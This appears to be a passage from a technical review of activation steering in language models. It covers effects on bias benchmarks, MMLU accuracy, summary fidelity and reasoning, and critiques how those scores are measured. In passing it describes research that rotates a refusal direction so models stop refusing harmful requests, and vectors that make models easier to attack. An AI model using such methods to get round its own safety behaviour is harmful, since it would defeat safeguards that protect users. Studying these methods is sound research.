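Here r is the share of questions for which the model names a group, and p is the share of those answers that match the stereotype. If a model names a group 90% of the time and 70% of those answers match the stereotype, its score is 0.9 × (2 × 0.7 − 1) = 0.36. If steering makes it name a group only 45% of the time, the score halves to 0.18, even though 70% of the answers that name a group still match the stereotype.

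They tested this on 11 categories of question with vectors that contrast stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score for ambiguous questions fell in all 11. For questions with a definite answer, BBQ uses only the 2p − 1 part, and that score fell in eight. A negative score means a bias against the stereotype, so a fall isn't always an improvement. By their figures, the score for definite-answer questions moved closer to zero in only four categories and further away in six, though all the values were small. In a separate test on six categories, steering switched 20.8% of the model's answers to "unknown" on questions where that was wrong.

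The loss of answers explains only part of the drop on ambiguous questions. Dividing each score by r gives the preference among the questions that the model answered, and this also fell in 10 of the 11 categories. For age, it fell from 0.35 to 0.15. Li and colleagues attribute more than half of the change to the answer rate in only 17% of the 99 combinations of settings. Some of the remaining drop could still be misleading, since the model may have stopped answering the questions that most invited a stereotype.

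The intervention was also strong, because the researchers subtracted eight times as much as ordinary projection does.

In Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, steering changed which group the model chose, but the model still chose one about as often as before. Its score for ambiguous questions therefore didn't change in any of the six categories tested, while its score for questions with a definite answer fell in all six.

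Abstention probably doesn't explain all of the gain in BBQ accuracy that Siddique and colleagues found in Mistral. If their test had the benchmark's usual mix of questions, a model that always chose "cannot be determined" would score about 50%, but the steered model scored 65%.

### Suppressing the intended output or an unrelated one

Steering can also improve a bias score by changing outputs that have nothing to do with bias. Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained and fine-tuned models in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. The paper defines intervention fidelity as the degree to which an intervention changes a model in the way its user intended.

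StereoSet's format shows how a total score can hide the difference. After "My friend is from Norway", a model chooses between a stereotyped sentence ("It's so cold there"), an anti-stereotyped one about beaches and an unrelated one about cookies. A good score requires the model to avoid the unrelated sentence and to choose equally between the other two. A simplified version is

score = 2 × the smaller of the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped shares

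The numbers below are invented.

| | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | Unrelated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 50% | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| Steering in model A | 40% | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Steering in model B | 50% | 40% | 10% | 80% |

Both models improve by 20 points. Model A chooses the stereotype less often, while model B chooses it as often as before and only gives fewer unrelated answers. Reporting the share of each of the three answer types would show the difference.

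Raedler and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning concentrates a model's activations in fewer directions, so that a vector for one behaviour overlaps more with others. Their result doesn't seem to hold for every fine-tuned model. *Beyond Bias Scores* tested five instruction-tuned models. In the four also tested on StereoSet, steering hardly changed how often the model preferred a related sentence to an unrelated one, although it did change Llama-3.2-3B's preference between groups on BBQ. The two studies used different vectors and tests, so both results may be correct.

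### A model's picture of its user

Stereotypes can also affect what a model infers about its user. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated conversations where users asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Only some users stated their age, gender, race or social class. The researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations to read what it had inferred about the user.

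Stereotyped topics strongly changed these assumptions. When users who hadn't mentioned their race brought up stereotypically Asian interests, the probe for Gemma 2 9B identified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. But when asked questions such as "What is my race?", the three models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then used the probes' weights as steering vectors. When they steered towards the group that a user had stated, the models rated that group as the most likely one in more than 77% of cases, even by the end of conversations full of contrary stereotypes. At very high strengths, however, the models answered with only the group's name, another fixed pattern.

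When users hadn't stated their group, the researchers steered the models towards "no information". This made some stereotyped assumptions less likely, but when users asked for things such as a story about their own culture, the models generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The probe had learned "no information" from introductions that didn't mention a group, so steering towards it may not counteract assumptions that the models form later from the topics of conversation.

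### Whether a general claim is possible

Steering can reduce stereotyping in particular cases, but the evidence doesn't support a general claim that it makes models more prejudiced or reliably makes them less so. The Mistral 7B results are the most useful evidence of a reduction because they cover several benchmarks and free text, though they come from one model and overlapping teams. The Qwen and Llama results show that a similar method can have different effects in different model families, so developers can't assume that a reduction in one model will carry over to another.

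The evidence on fixed patterns is equally specific. One vector produced a stock opening, several refusal methods preserved a pattern the model already had, and ALTSTEER made refusals more informative in a model that usually gave bare ones. None of these studies measured both repeated wording and social stereotypes in the same steered answers, so they cannot show how often a model avoids a stereotype only by giving a stock reply.

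## What steering for other aims costs on knowledge and reasoning tests

Someone who steers a model to be friendlier or more honest still needs it to get facts and calculations right. Researchers usually check this with MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra. The drops in accuracy they report range from almost none to 20 percentage points.

### A large loss with Auto Steer

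The largest losses come from Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a plain-language request, such as "be funny", into changes to several sparse autoencoder features. It generates texts with and without the requested behaviour, finds the features that distinguish them, and chooses a new value for each feature. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 14 requests on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each request, the models answered 171 MMLU questions, three per subject, and wrote a chain of thought before each answer.

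The researchers compared Auto Steer with putting the request in the prompt, doing both, and making no request. GPT-4o mini rated each answer from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour.

| Model | Condition | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | No request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
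| Llama 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | No request | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer scored 20 points below prompting on the smaller model and 13 points below it on the larger one. It scored 18 and 12 points below the no-request baseline, a comparison that isolates the effect of steering.

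The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the request. With Auto Steer, the 8B model scored 61.4% when steered to be persuasive and 60.8% when steered to be concise or diplomatic. It scored 33.3% when steered to be emotional, 32.2% when humorous and 24.7% when educational, the last being about the rate of random guessing. Coherence for those three was between 1.4 and 1.8. The 70B model fell to 36.3% when steered to be motivational. Each accuracy score is based on 171 questions and has a margin of error of up to about 7 points, so small differences between requests mean little, but the gap between 61% and 25% is much larger than that margin.

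The models already answer exam questions diplomatically, so steering for diplomacy added little. Humour and emotion were almost absent from the unsteered answers, and steering increased them sharply. Sprejer and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the steering mechanism rather than the behaviours, because asking for the same behaviours in the prompt did not reduce accuracy. But prompting raised the behaviour score by only 0.20 points on the 8B model and 0.02 on the 70B model, so it may have preserved accuracy partly by changing so little. The better evidence is that combining prompting with Auto Steer on the 8B model produced both more of the requested behaviour and more correct answers than Auto Steer alone.

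The scoring rule matters too. The models had to mark their final answer with a tag, and the researchers counted any answer without a valid tag as wrong. Accuracy is therefore a product:

accuracy = share of answers with a valid tag × accuracy of those answers

If 30% of the steered answers had no valid tag and the rest were right 66% of the time, accuracy would be 0.70 × 0.66 = 46%. This matches the observed score, so missing tags could explain the drop without any loss of knowledge. The true share of missing tags may be lower, but Srivastav found that most of the accuracy lost when steering between languages came from outputs with no valid answer.

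Sprejer and colleagues conclude that steering disrupts the computation behind accurate reasoning. They cite a correlation of about 0.3 between coherence and accuracy in both models. Accuracy was 30% to 35% for answers rated 1 for coherence and 70% to 90% for those rated 5. The scoring rule probably produces part of this correlation, because a text that becomes incoherent before the tag is also marked wrong.

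They also tested only the tool's default strength. A coherence score of 2 on their scale means a reader can make out some relevant ideas but little else, so the default was probably too strong for the 8B model. A lower strength might have kept some of the behaviour with a much smaller drop in test scores.

### Small losses with other methods

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, found much smaller losses. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B's choices in moral dilemmas change when the text mentions good consequences, vivid suffering or a family member. For each kind of detail, they made a vector from pairs of dilemmas with and without it, giving more weight to pairs where the detail changed the model's choice. After adding the vector, they rescaled each activation to its original length.

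The model scored 68.8% on MMLU without steering and between 65.7% and 67.8% at the strongest settings in either direction, a loss of 1 to 3 points. The intended effect was also modest. Full strength changed the probability of choosing the rule-breaking action by about 9 to 13 percentage points, as estimated from the researchers' fitted lines.

A second study of moral steering, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), covered more models. The researchers made vectors for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and tested 11 models on 2,000 MMLU questions. They measured steering strength as the length of the added vector divided by the average length of an activation at that layer. At strengths up to 0.2, no model lost more than 2.25 points, and nine lost less than one. At 0.4, the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B lost up to 5.2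 and 4.65 points, while their instruction-tuned versions lost less than one. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning makes models more robust to steering, but they also steered the base and instruction-tuned versions at very different layers, such as layers 18 and 3 in Qwen.

Steering had little opportunity to do damage in this set-up. The researchers changed the activation of only the last token in the prompt, then compared the model's scores for the letters A, B, C and D without having it write any text. One of the 11 models, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B, scored 26.45% without steering, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while its base version scored 76% in a companion test. The letter scores evidently did not capture the tuned model's knowledge, so its stability under steering is not evidence that steering is harmless.

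Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate activations instead of adding to them. They choose a plane that contains the refusal direction, b₁, and a perpendicular direction, b₂, which reflects how the refusal direction varies between layers. If p is the part of the activation h that lies in this plane, the steered activation is

h' = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

Suppose an activation is (3, 4, 12) and the plane consists of the first two numbers, so p has length 5. Rotating to 90° gives (0, 5, 12), and rotating to 180° gives (−5, 0, 12). At every angle, p keeps its length of 5 and the whole activation keeps its length of 13, so the steered part can't grow to dominate the rest.

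As the angle went through a full circle, the models moved from refusing harmful requests to answering them and back. Vu and Nguyen tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters at 10° intervals, on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. Accuracy mostly stayed close to its unsteered level, except that Qwen2.5-3B got worse on every benchmark between 160° and 280°, perhaps because other features lay in the same plane. When the researchers instead used the plane through the current activation and the refusal direction, in which addition and projection also operate, accuracy dropped considerably at most angles not near 90°.

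A further safeguard probably helped keep the scores stable. Vu and Nguyen rotated only activations that pointed towards refusal, and activations on harmless requests tend to point the other way. Benchmark questions are harmless, so the method may have left many of their activations unchanged. This is useful in practice, but it means the test measured how well the method leaves ordinary questions unaffected more than how well a model reasons while steered.

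A model can also become less safe while its test scores stay fairly stable. The vectors that Li and colleagues used to make models easier to attack mostly changed scores on MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, by less than 5 points, although the largest change was 12.3 points.

### Costs that appear only in longer text

A model can make up facts when it writes a summary, but not when it answers a question with a single letter. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested steering on summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. It used difference-of-means vectors to change the topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading level of summaries by 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

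Summary quality fell substantially at strengths above 2. The models first invented facts that fit the steering target. Some summaries steered toward positive sentiment, for example, contained happy events that were not in the source. Sentiment vectors caused this more often than reading-level vectors, presumably because a text can become simpler without changing the events it describes. At higher strengths, the summaries turned into repeated words associated with the target. Toxicity vectors were the most destructive and often produced loops of toxic keywords instead of a toxic summary. Larger models withstood stronger steering.

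Braun and colleagues found the invented facts by reading the summaries. Their main automated measures compare a summary's wording or meaning with a reference text, so one false detail in an otherwise faithful summary hardly changes the score. They acknowledge that these measures can miss such subtle errors, so steering may start to produce invented facts at lower strengths than the quality scores suggest.

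Prompting barely affected quality, but in small models it gave less control than steering. Llama 1B's news summaries averaged −0.08 on a sentiment scale with a neutral prompt, 0.27 with a prompt asking for optimism, and 0.79 with steering at strength 2. In larger models, prompting and steering gave about equal control. Combining them allowed weaker steering. In Gemma 12B, strength 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment about as far as strength 1.5 without one.

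### Why the results differ

The four studies that measured accuracy differ in both the steering and the test.

| Study | Steering | Form of the test | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprejer and colleagues | Several features, default strength | Chain of thought, then a tagged answer | 12 to 18 points lost |
| Sauter and Schirmer | One vector, activation length kept | MMLU with five worked examples | 1 to 3 points lost |
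| Yu and colleagues | One vector, last prompt token only | Scores for four letters | At most 2.25 points lost up to strength 0.2 |
| Vu and Nguyen | Rotation of selected activations | Six 100-question tests | Mostly stable |

Differences in steering strength are the most likely reason for the gap. Auto Steer's default strength left the 8B model's text barely coherent, while the other studies mostly used strengths at which models still functioned normally. Within that range, losses grew quickly as strength increased. In the study by Yu and colleagues, raising the strength from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the largest loss from 0.6 to 2.85 points in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and from 2.15 to 5.2 points in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

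**The number of features** may also contribute to the loss. Yu and colleagues also steered with the combined direction of the ten sparse autoencoder features closest to each moral vector. At a strength of 0.2, this lowered the instruction-tuned Llama model's score by about 3.4 points, compared with 0.6 or less for the ordinary vector. The other three models they tested lost at most 1.3 points. The combined direction usually changed moral answers more too, so the larger loss may be partly due to its stronger effect.

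**Steering every token** did more damage on tests of general ability, including MMLU, than steering only some tokens in an experiment that kept the direction and models the same. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty or compassion after a system prompt had told them to behave badly. They pushed either every token equally or only tokens whose activations fell on the wrong side of a boundary. With honesty steering on Llama, all the methods kept coherence at about 87 to 89 out of 100, so accuracy tests are still needed even when coherence is high.

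**Answer format** can lower a score even when the model has solved the problem. Vu and Nguyen scored answers to the GSM8K mathematics problems with a strict method, which required a set format, and a lenient one, which took the last number in the text as the answer. Steered models often reached the right number but wrote it in the wrong form, so their strict scores were much lower than their lenient ones. Multiple-choice tests that compare the model's scores for each answer letter avoid this problem, but they skip the written reasoning in which a model could go wrong.

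None of these experiments varied all four factors separately, so they don't show how many of Auto Steer's lost points each factor explains. Running Auto Steer at several strengths, with both letter scores and written answers, would answer much of that question.

### Ten answers repaired and ten broken

An average score can stay the same while many individual answers change. For example, if a model gets 70 of 100 questions right without steering, and steering corrects 10 of its wrong answers but makes 10 of its right ones wrong, the score is still 70.

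| | Right with steering | Wrong with steering |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without steering** | 60 | 10 |
| **Wrong without steering** | 10 | 20 |

Accuracy is 70% in both cases because the change in accuracy is the share of answers repaired minus the share broken, and here the two are equal. But a fifth of the results have switched between right and wrong. The model now fails one in seven of the questions it used to get right, which matters to users who relied on those answers.

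Sauter and Schirmer's results on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement, show a similar effect across subjects. Steering strongly against the emotional direction lowered average accuracy from 65.5% to 62.8%, but accuracy on common-sense morality fell from 70.8% to 58.6%. Steering strongly the other way raised common-sense accuracy slightly, to 72.0%, but lowered accuracy on virtue questions from 86.8% to 78.3%. On two of the five parts, the model scored almost exactly 50% at every strength, as if it were giving the same answer to nearly every question. Including those parts made the average look more stable, because their scores couldn't reflect any damage.

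Two other experiments suggest why the same vector can produce both gains and losses. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a vector built to favour correct answers favoured incorrect ones on questions where the model initially favoured the incorrect answer. *SteerCheck* (2026) tested vectors that increased support for correct answers when the user was mistaken. In three of four combinations of model and scoring method, the same vectors reduced that support too much when the user was right. The vectors seemed to make the models disagree with users more, rather than make them more accurate. A test with only mistaken users would have shown only the improvement.

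The remedy is to report the answers that steering corrects separately from the answers it makes wrong. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) does this for a different outcome, whether a model admits it used a hint. When a model samples its answers at random, researchers also need to run the unsteered model twice, because some answers will switch between right and wrong without any steering.

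### What a stable MMLU score means for reasoning

If MMLU accuracy holds steady at a given steering strength, the model can probably still use most of its knowledge and recognise correct options. But guessing hides part of any loss. A model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest scores 70% on average. If steering reduces the share it knows to 56%, its average score falls only to 67%.

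The score is much weaker evidence about long reasoning, especially if the model answered with a single letter. Suppose each step of a solution is correct 99% of the time without steering and 97% with it. On a one-step question, the loss is 2 points. On a 20-step problem, the chance of getting every step right falls from 0.99²⁰ = 82% to 0.97²⁰ = 54%. Real models can correct their mistakes, so the loss could be smaller, unless steering also weakens that ability.

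MMLU also mixes questions that depend on memory with ones that depend on logic. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), steering meant to make reasoning less dependent on content sharply lowered scores on factual subjects, while scores on formal logic often held up better.

Harder tests leave more room for reasoning to fail, but the 2026 results on them come mostly from vectors aimed at reasoning itself. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) steered Gemma 3 12B with three supposed reasoning features, one at a time. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was 26.7% without steering and between 10.0% and 26.7% with it. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy was 37.9% without steering and between 13.6% and 33.3% with it. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below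 the 25% expected from guessing. Many of the answers in that run were probably missing or unreadable, so worse reasoning alone can't explain the drop.

Difficult tests can also understate the harm from steering, because the score of a model that already solves few problems can't fall much. The fairest test of style or value steering would give a reasoning model mathematics, science and coding problems that it usually solves, let it write out its full chain of thought, and count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones. Sprejer and colleagues came closest by asking for written reasoning, but they used ordinary chat models and exam questions that often need only a few steps.

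## Vectors meant to improve reasoning and how far the gains carry over

Some researchers use steering to make models reason more accurately, and they report large gains, mostly in mathematics. Such gains can have a trivial cause, as Xie's result with the word "First" showed. They can also be narrow, because researchers usually test a vector on the kind of problem they made it from.

### Vectors from labelled reasoning traces

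Reasoning models backtrack, express uncertainty and try out examples more often than ordinary chat models do. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) made vectors for these behaviors in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. They used three distilled models, which DeepSeek had made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on the output of R1, its large reasoning model.

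It is hard to write two texts that differ only in whether the model backtracks, so they took their examples from the models' own reasoning:

1. The models worked through 500 tasks, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking.
2. GPT-4o labelled each passage as deduction, backtracking, uncertainty, example testing or another of six categories.
3. For each habit, the researchers averaged the activations over the passages with that label and subtracted the average over all the text. They included the token just before each passage, because the model must turn to backtracking before it writes the first word of it.
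4. They chose the layer where adding the vector would most change the next-token probabilities, leaving out early layers that mainly reflect individual words.

Subtracting the average over all the text, labelled passages included, hardly matters. If a share f of the tokens has the label, then

mean(labelled) − mean(all) = (1 − f) × (mean(labelled) − mean(rest))

The direction is the same and only the length differs, and the researchers rescaled the vectors anyway.

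On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for a reasoning habit generally made that habit more frequent, and subtracting it made the habit rarer. Venhoff and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their experiment shows that the vectors can control reasoning habits but not whether they improve reasoning. The vectors for uncertainty and backtracking also overlapped moderately, so steering one habit may change the other.

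### Keeping only stable moments of reflection

SEAL (Chen et al., 2025) uses a similar vector to make models reflect less. It labels paragraphs by keyword instead of using GPT-4o. Paragraphs that contain a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" count as reflection or a change of approach, and the rest count as ordinary reasoning. The vector is the difference between the average activations at the first tokens of the two kinds of paragraph, and SEAL subtracts it while the model reasons.

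In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether these keywords mark a real tendency to reflect. They took 541 such paragraphs from the reasoning of DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, cut the text off just before each one, and had the model continue from there ten times. In 292 cases, no continuation contained reflection or a change of approach. Only 36 paragraphs (6.7%) passed the stability test, which required the behaviour in at least eight of the ten continuations.

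Their explanation treats the activation at the start of a paragraph as

h = zδ + context + noise

where δ is the direction for reflection, and z is 1 if the model is committed to reflecting and 0 if it isn't. If the commitment occurs with probability p, averaging over many paragraphs leaves only p̄δ, where p̄ is the average of p. In the full set p̄ was 0.167, so the vector contained about a sixth of the possible signal. Among the 36 stable paragraphs it was about 0.9.

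The researchers made their vector from the stable paragraphs and removed four directions related to the content of the questions. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and limited each answer to 4,096 tokens.

| Condition | Accuracy | Average words | Average reflection keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.8% | 1,547 | 39.1 |
| Prompt asking for less reflection | 67.2% | 1,116 | 24.3 |
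| SEAL | 73.4% | 1,103 | 10.3 |
| Stable paragraphs, content removed | 78.4% | 1,008 | 10.7 |

Most of the improvement over SEAL came from the filter. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, SEAL scored 42.6%, filtering alone raised this to 49.6%, and removing the content directions as well gave 50.4%. Five vectors made from random sets of 36 paragraphs averaged 42.5%, so the gain came from the choice of paragraphs rather than their number.

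That control also casts doubt on the explanation. The method scales the vector to length one, so a weak signal does harm only if the noise is large relative to it. Averaging over 36 paragraphs instead of 541 should leave nearly four times as much independent noise, yet the random sets did as well as the full set. Perhaps the unstable paragraphs systematically shift the vector in a different direction instead of just adding noise.

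The researchers chose the cut-off of eight in ten by comparing results on MATH-500 itself, which may slightly inflate the final score. They also describe reflection as resistant to prompting, although the prompt reduced reflection keywords by 38%.

### Whether shorter reasoning explains the gain

An answer that reaches the token limit before giving a final result counts as wrong. Steering shortened the answers by about a third, so part of the gain probably comes from more answers finishing within the limit. Unfinished answers lower the score in the same way as missing tags did in the Auto Steer test.

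If 70% of the unsteered answers finish and 87% of those are right, accuracy is 61%. Steering that raises the share that finish to 90% and changes nothing else would bring accuracy to 78%. These shares are invented, but they show that the measured scores could arise without any improvement in reasoning.

Results with the 1,024-token limit support this account. The full method raised accuracy from 18.2% to 50.4%, a gain of 32 points, compared with 18 points at 4,096 tokens. Without steering, the model's accuracy was 43 points higher at 4,096 tokens than at 1,024, so the lower limit must have cut short many solutions that would have been right. Zhuang and colleagues did not test a limit above 4,096 tokens, where the benefit might shrink further.

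Average length doesn't fully explain SEAL's gain, because SEAL scored six points higher than the prompt with answers of almost the same average length. The two methods may still have differed in how many answers reached the limit, which the researchers don't report. Whatever its cause, the gain is useful to a user who has to work within a fixed limit.

### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

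Reinforcement learning produces a steering vector by trial and error. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, added one vector after every layer, set them all to zero, and trained only these vectors. The model writes several answers to each problem and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer then changes the vectors by

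Δv = η × (reward − average reward) × ∇ log P(answer)

where η is a small step size and the last term is the direction that makes the answer more likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25. The right answers get a weight of 0.75 and become more likely, while the wrong ones get −0.25 and become less likely.

The table gives accuracy on MATH, a larger set of competition problems, including the results for vectors trained on the easier GSM8K.

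| Model | Untrained | Full fine-tuning on MATH | Vectors trained on MATH | Vectors trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 44.5% | 51.4% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.8% | 27.4% | 22.1% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 32.5% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 48.5% |

The vectors beat full fine-tuning in one model and came within about five points of it in the others. Two of the models started with scores near zero, which exaggerates their improvement. The reward counted only answers in a required format, so those two models probably learned to use the format as well as to do better mathematics.

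In larger experiments, vectors came even closer to full fine-tuning. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 42.9% with vectors and 43.8% with full fine-tuning, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.8% and 26.4%. Without steering, Qwen scored 14.3% with random sampling and 24.8% when it always chose the most likely token, and Llama scored 11.7% and 21.5%. Switching off random sampling alone would therefore give Llama roughly 70% of the gain it got from vectors.

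The same study trained vectors at single layers. In Qwen, a vector at the last layer mainly made answers begin with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt of the unsteered model gave about three quarters of that vector's gain. Vectors at most earlier layers produced larger gains, so an opening word is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

These successes show that adding a constant vector can improve mathematical accuracy a great deal, but not that a difference of means would find such a vector. Training adjusts the vector based on its effect on the model's answers, so it accounts for what later layers do to the vector. It can also coordinate vectors across all layers, using thousands of problems with known answers. A difference of means is calculated without checking whether adding it helps, and it also picks up incidental differences, such as the length of the solutions.

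In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared difference-of-means vectors with sparse autoencoder features for triggering step-by-step reasoning. The features worked much better in every model they compared, and the difference-of-means vectors failed completely in some models. The researchers attribute this to formatting and wordiness mixed into the vectors.

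### Steering only when the model is likely to fail

Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, found in early experiments that steering corrected some wrong answers but made some right ones wrong. Their method, AdaRAS, is meant to steer the model only on problems it would otherwise get wrong.

AdaRAS changes individual neurons, the values a feed-forward block computes before adding its result to the residual stream. For each of about 15 problems, the researchers compared four pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. They kept only neurons whose average value was positive for one kind of solution and negative for the other, and steered the 50 with the largest differences, about 0.03% of all neurons.

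AdaRAS steers the model only if a small classifier predicts that the model will fail. The classifier uses the model's activations on the prompt, before the answer begins. On AIME problems, its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.5 for chance.

Steering only the problems a model is predicted to get wrong can increase the net gain, even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems, and steering would correct 20% of its wrong answers and break 10% of its right ones. Steering every problem corrects 10 answers and breaks 5, a net gain of 5. If the predictor flags 80% of the failures and 20% of the successes, steering only the flagged problems corrects 8 and breaks 1, a net gain of 7. This assumes that steering corrects and breaks answers at the same rates on flagged problems as on the others.

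The table gives the number of AIME problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved.

| Condition | AIME 2024 (23 problems) | AIME 2025 (22 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 9 |
| AdaRAS without the predictor | 13 | 10 |
| AdaRAS | 14 | 12 |
| Random neurons | 8 | 6 |

The paper reports gains of more than 13 percentage points, but each gain amounts to only three problems. The predictor accounts for one extra problem in 2024 and two in 2025, too few to show that it works. Removing the phrase "Let's think step by step" from the prompt changed the unsteered model's results by a similar amount, from 11 problems solved to 7 in 2024 and from 9 to 11 in 2025.

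The gain from steering also depended on how the model chose its tokens. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model always took the most likely token, AdaRAS raised its accuracy from 56.5% to 65.2% on AIME 2024 and from 63.6% to 77.3% on AIME 2025. With the random sampling recommended for Qwen3, AdaRAS raised accuracy only from 60.9% to 62.0% on AIME 2024 and from 75.0% to 76.1% on AIME 2025. Random sampling without steering had already produced much of the improvement that seemed to come from AdaRAS.

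The gains are smaller on larger tests, where results are more reliable. With steering, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 8 more of 150 older AIME problems, 8 more of the 500 in MATH-500, and 10 more of the 1,319 in GSM8K.

### From one model to a related one

A steering vector can be added only to activations of the same length, so researchers usually test transfer within a model family. Zhuang and colleagues used their filtered vector unchanged in two other reasoning models of the same size and architecture. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 66.2% to 81.6% in Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B and from 72.6% to 81.2% in DeepScaleR-1.5B. Transferring SEAL's vector to the same models gave 76.6% and 75.2%. These models, which had similar training data, therefore seem to share the reflection direction. Their answers also became shorter under the same 4,096-token limit, so the doubt about unfinished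 answers applies here too.

Vectors trained by reinforcement learning transferred less evenly. Sinii and colleagues moved them between base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of the same models and measured

share of gain kept = gain with borrowed vectors / gain with the model's own vectors

Across 14 pairings, vectors taken from one model and used in another gave a median of about a third of the gain from the receiving model's own vectors. In all three families, vectors from a base model worked better in its instruction-tuned version than the reverse. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the shares were 94% from base to instruction-tuned and 38% in the other direction. In one pairing, vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered the score of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, even though the two models share an architecture and a common ancestor. The drop was about a third the size of the gain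 from that model's own vectors.

These experiments don't test whether vectors transfer from an ordinary instruction-tuned model to a reasoning model distilled from the same base. A user who steers a chat model and later replaces it with its reasoning counterpart would need to test the vector again.

### From one kind of problem to another

Trained vectors carry over well within mathematics. On MATH, vectors trained on GSM8K achieved 87% to 104% of the gain from training on MATH directly (last column of the table for MATH), and on GSM8K, vectors trained on MATH achieved 64% to 94% of the gain from training on GSM8K. Some of what carried over may again be the tests' shared answer format, but the result also held in the instruction-tuned Llama model, whose starting scores were much higher.

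AdaRAS provides the best evidence for transfer from mathematics to programming. Dong and colleagues selected neurons using AIME mathematics problems, then steered them on seven other benchmarks. Accuracy rose on all seven, by 1 to 5.5 points. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the model solved 275 of 378, up from 260 without steering. Steering the AIME neurons worked at least as well as steering neurons selected for each benchmark.

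However, only the neurons transferred from mathematics to programming. The failure predictor for the programming tasks was trained on programming data, so a user with a new kind of problem would still need examples of it to train one. Two of the seven benchmarks also reuse the tasks of two others, with stricter tests.

He et al. tested steering on a wider range of tasks. They selected sparse autoencoder features using GSM8K and steered them only at the first step of the answer, without asking the model to reason. The table compares accuracy with and without steering. In the logic task, the model must determine the order of three objects.

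| Model | GSM8K | Logic task | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% → 73.3% | 50.8% → 61.6% | 28.7% → 28.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% → 88.8% | 94.0% → 93.6% | 41.9% → 44.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% → 60.6% | 39.6% → 66.4% | 26.7% → 24.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% → 60.0% | 83.2% → 88.4% | 32.8% → 27.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% → 74.0% | 59.6% → 65.6% | 30.8% → 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% → 70.9% | 86.4% → 95.6% | 32.3% → 33.3% |

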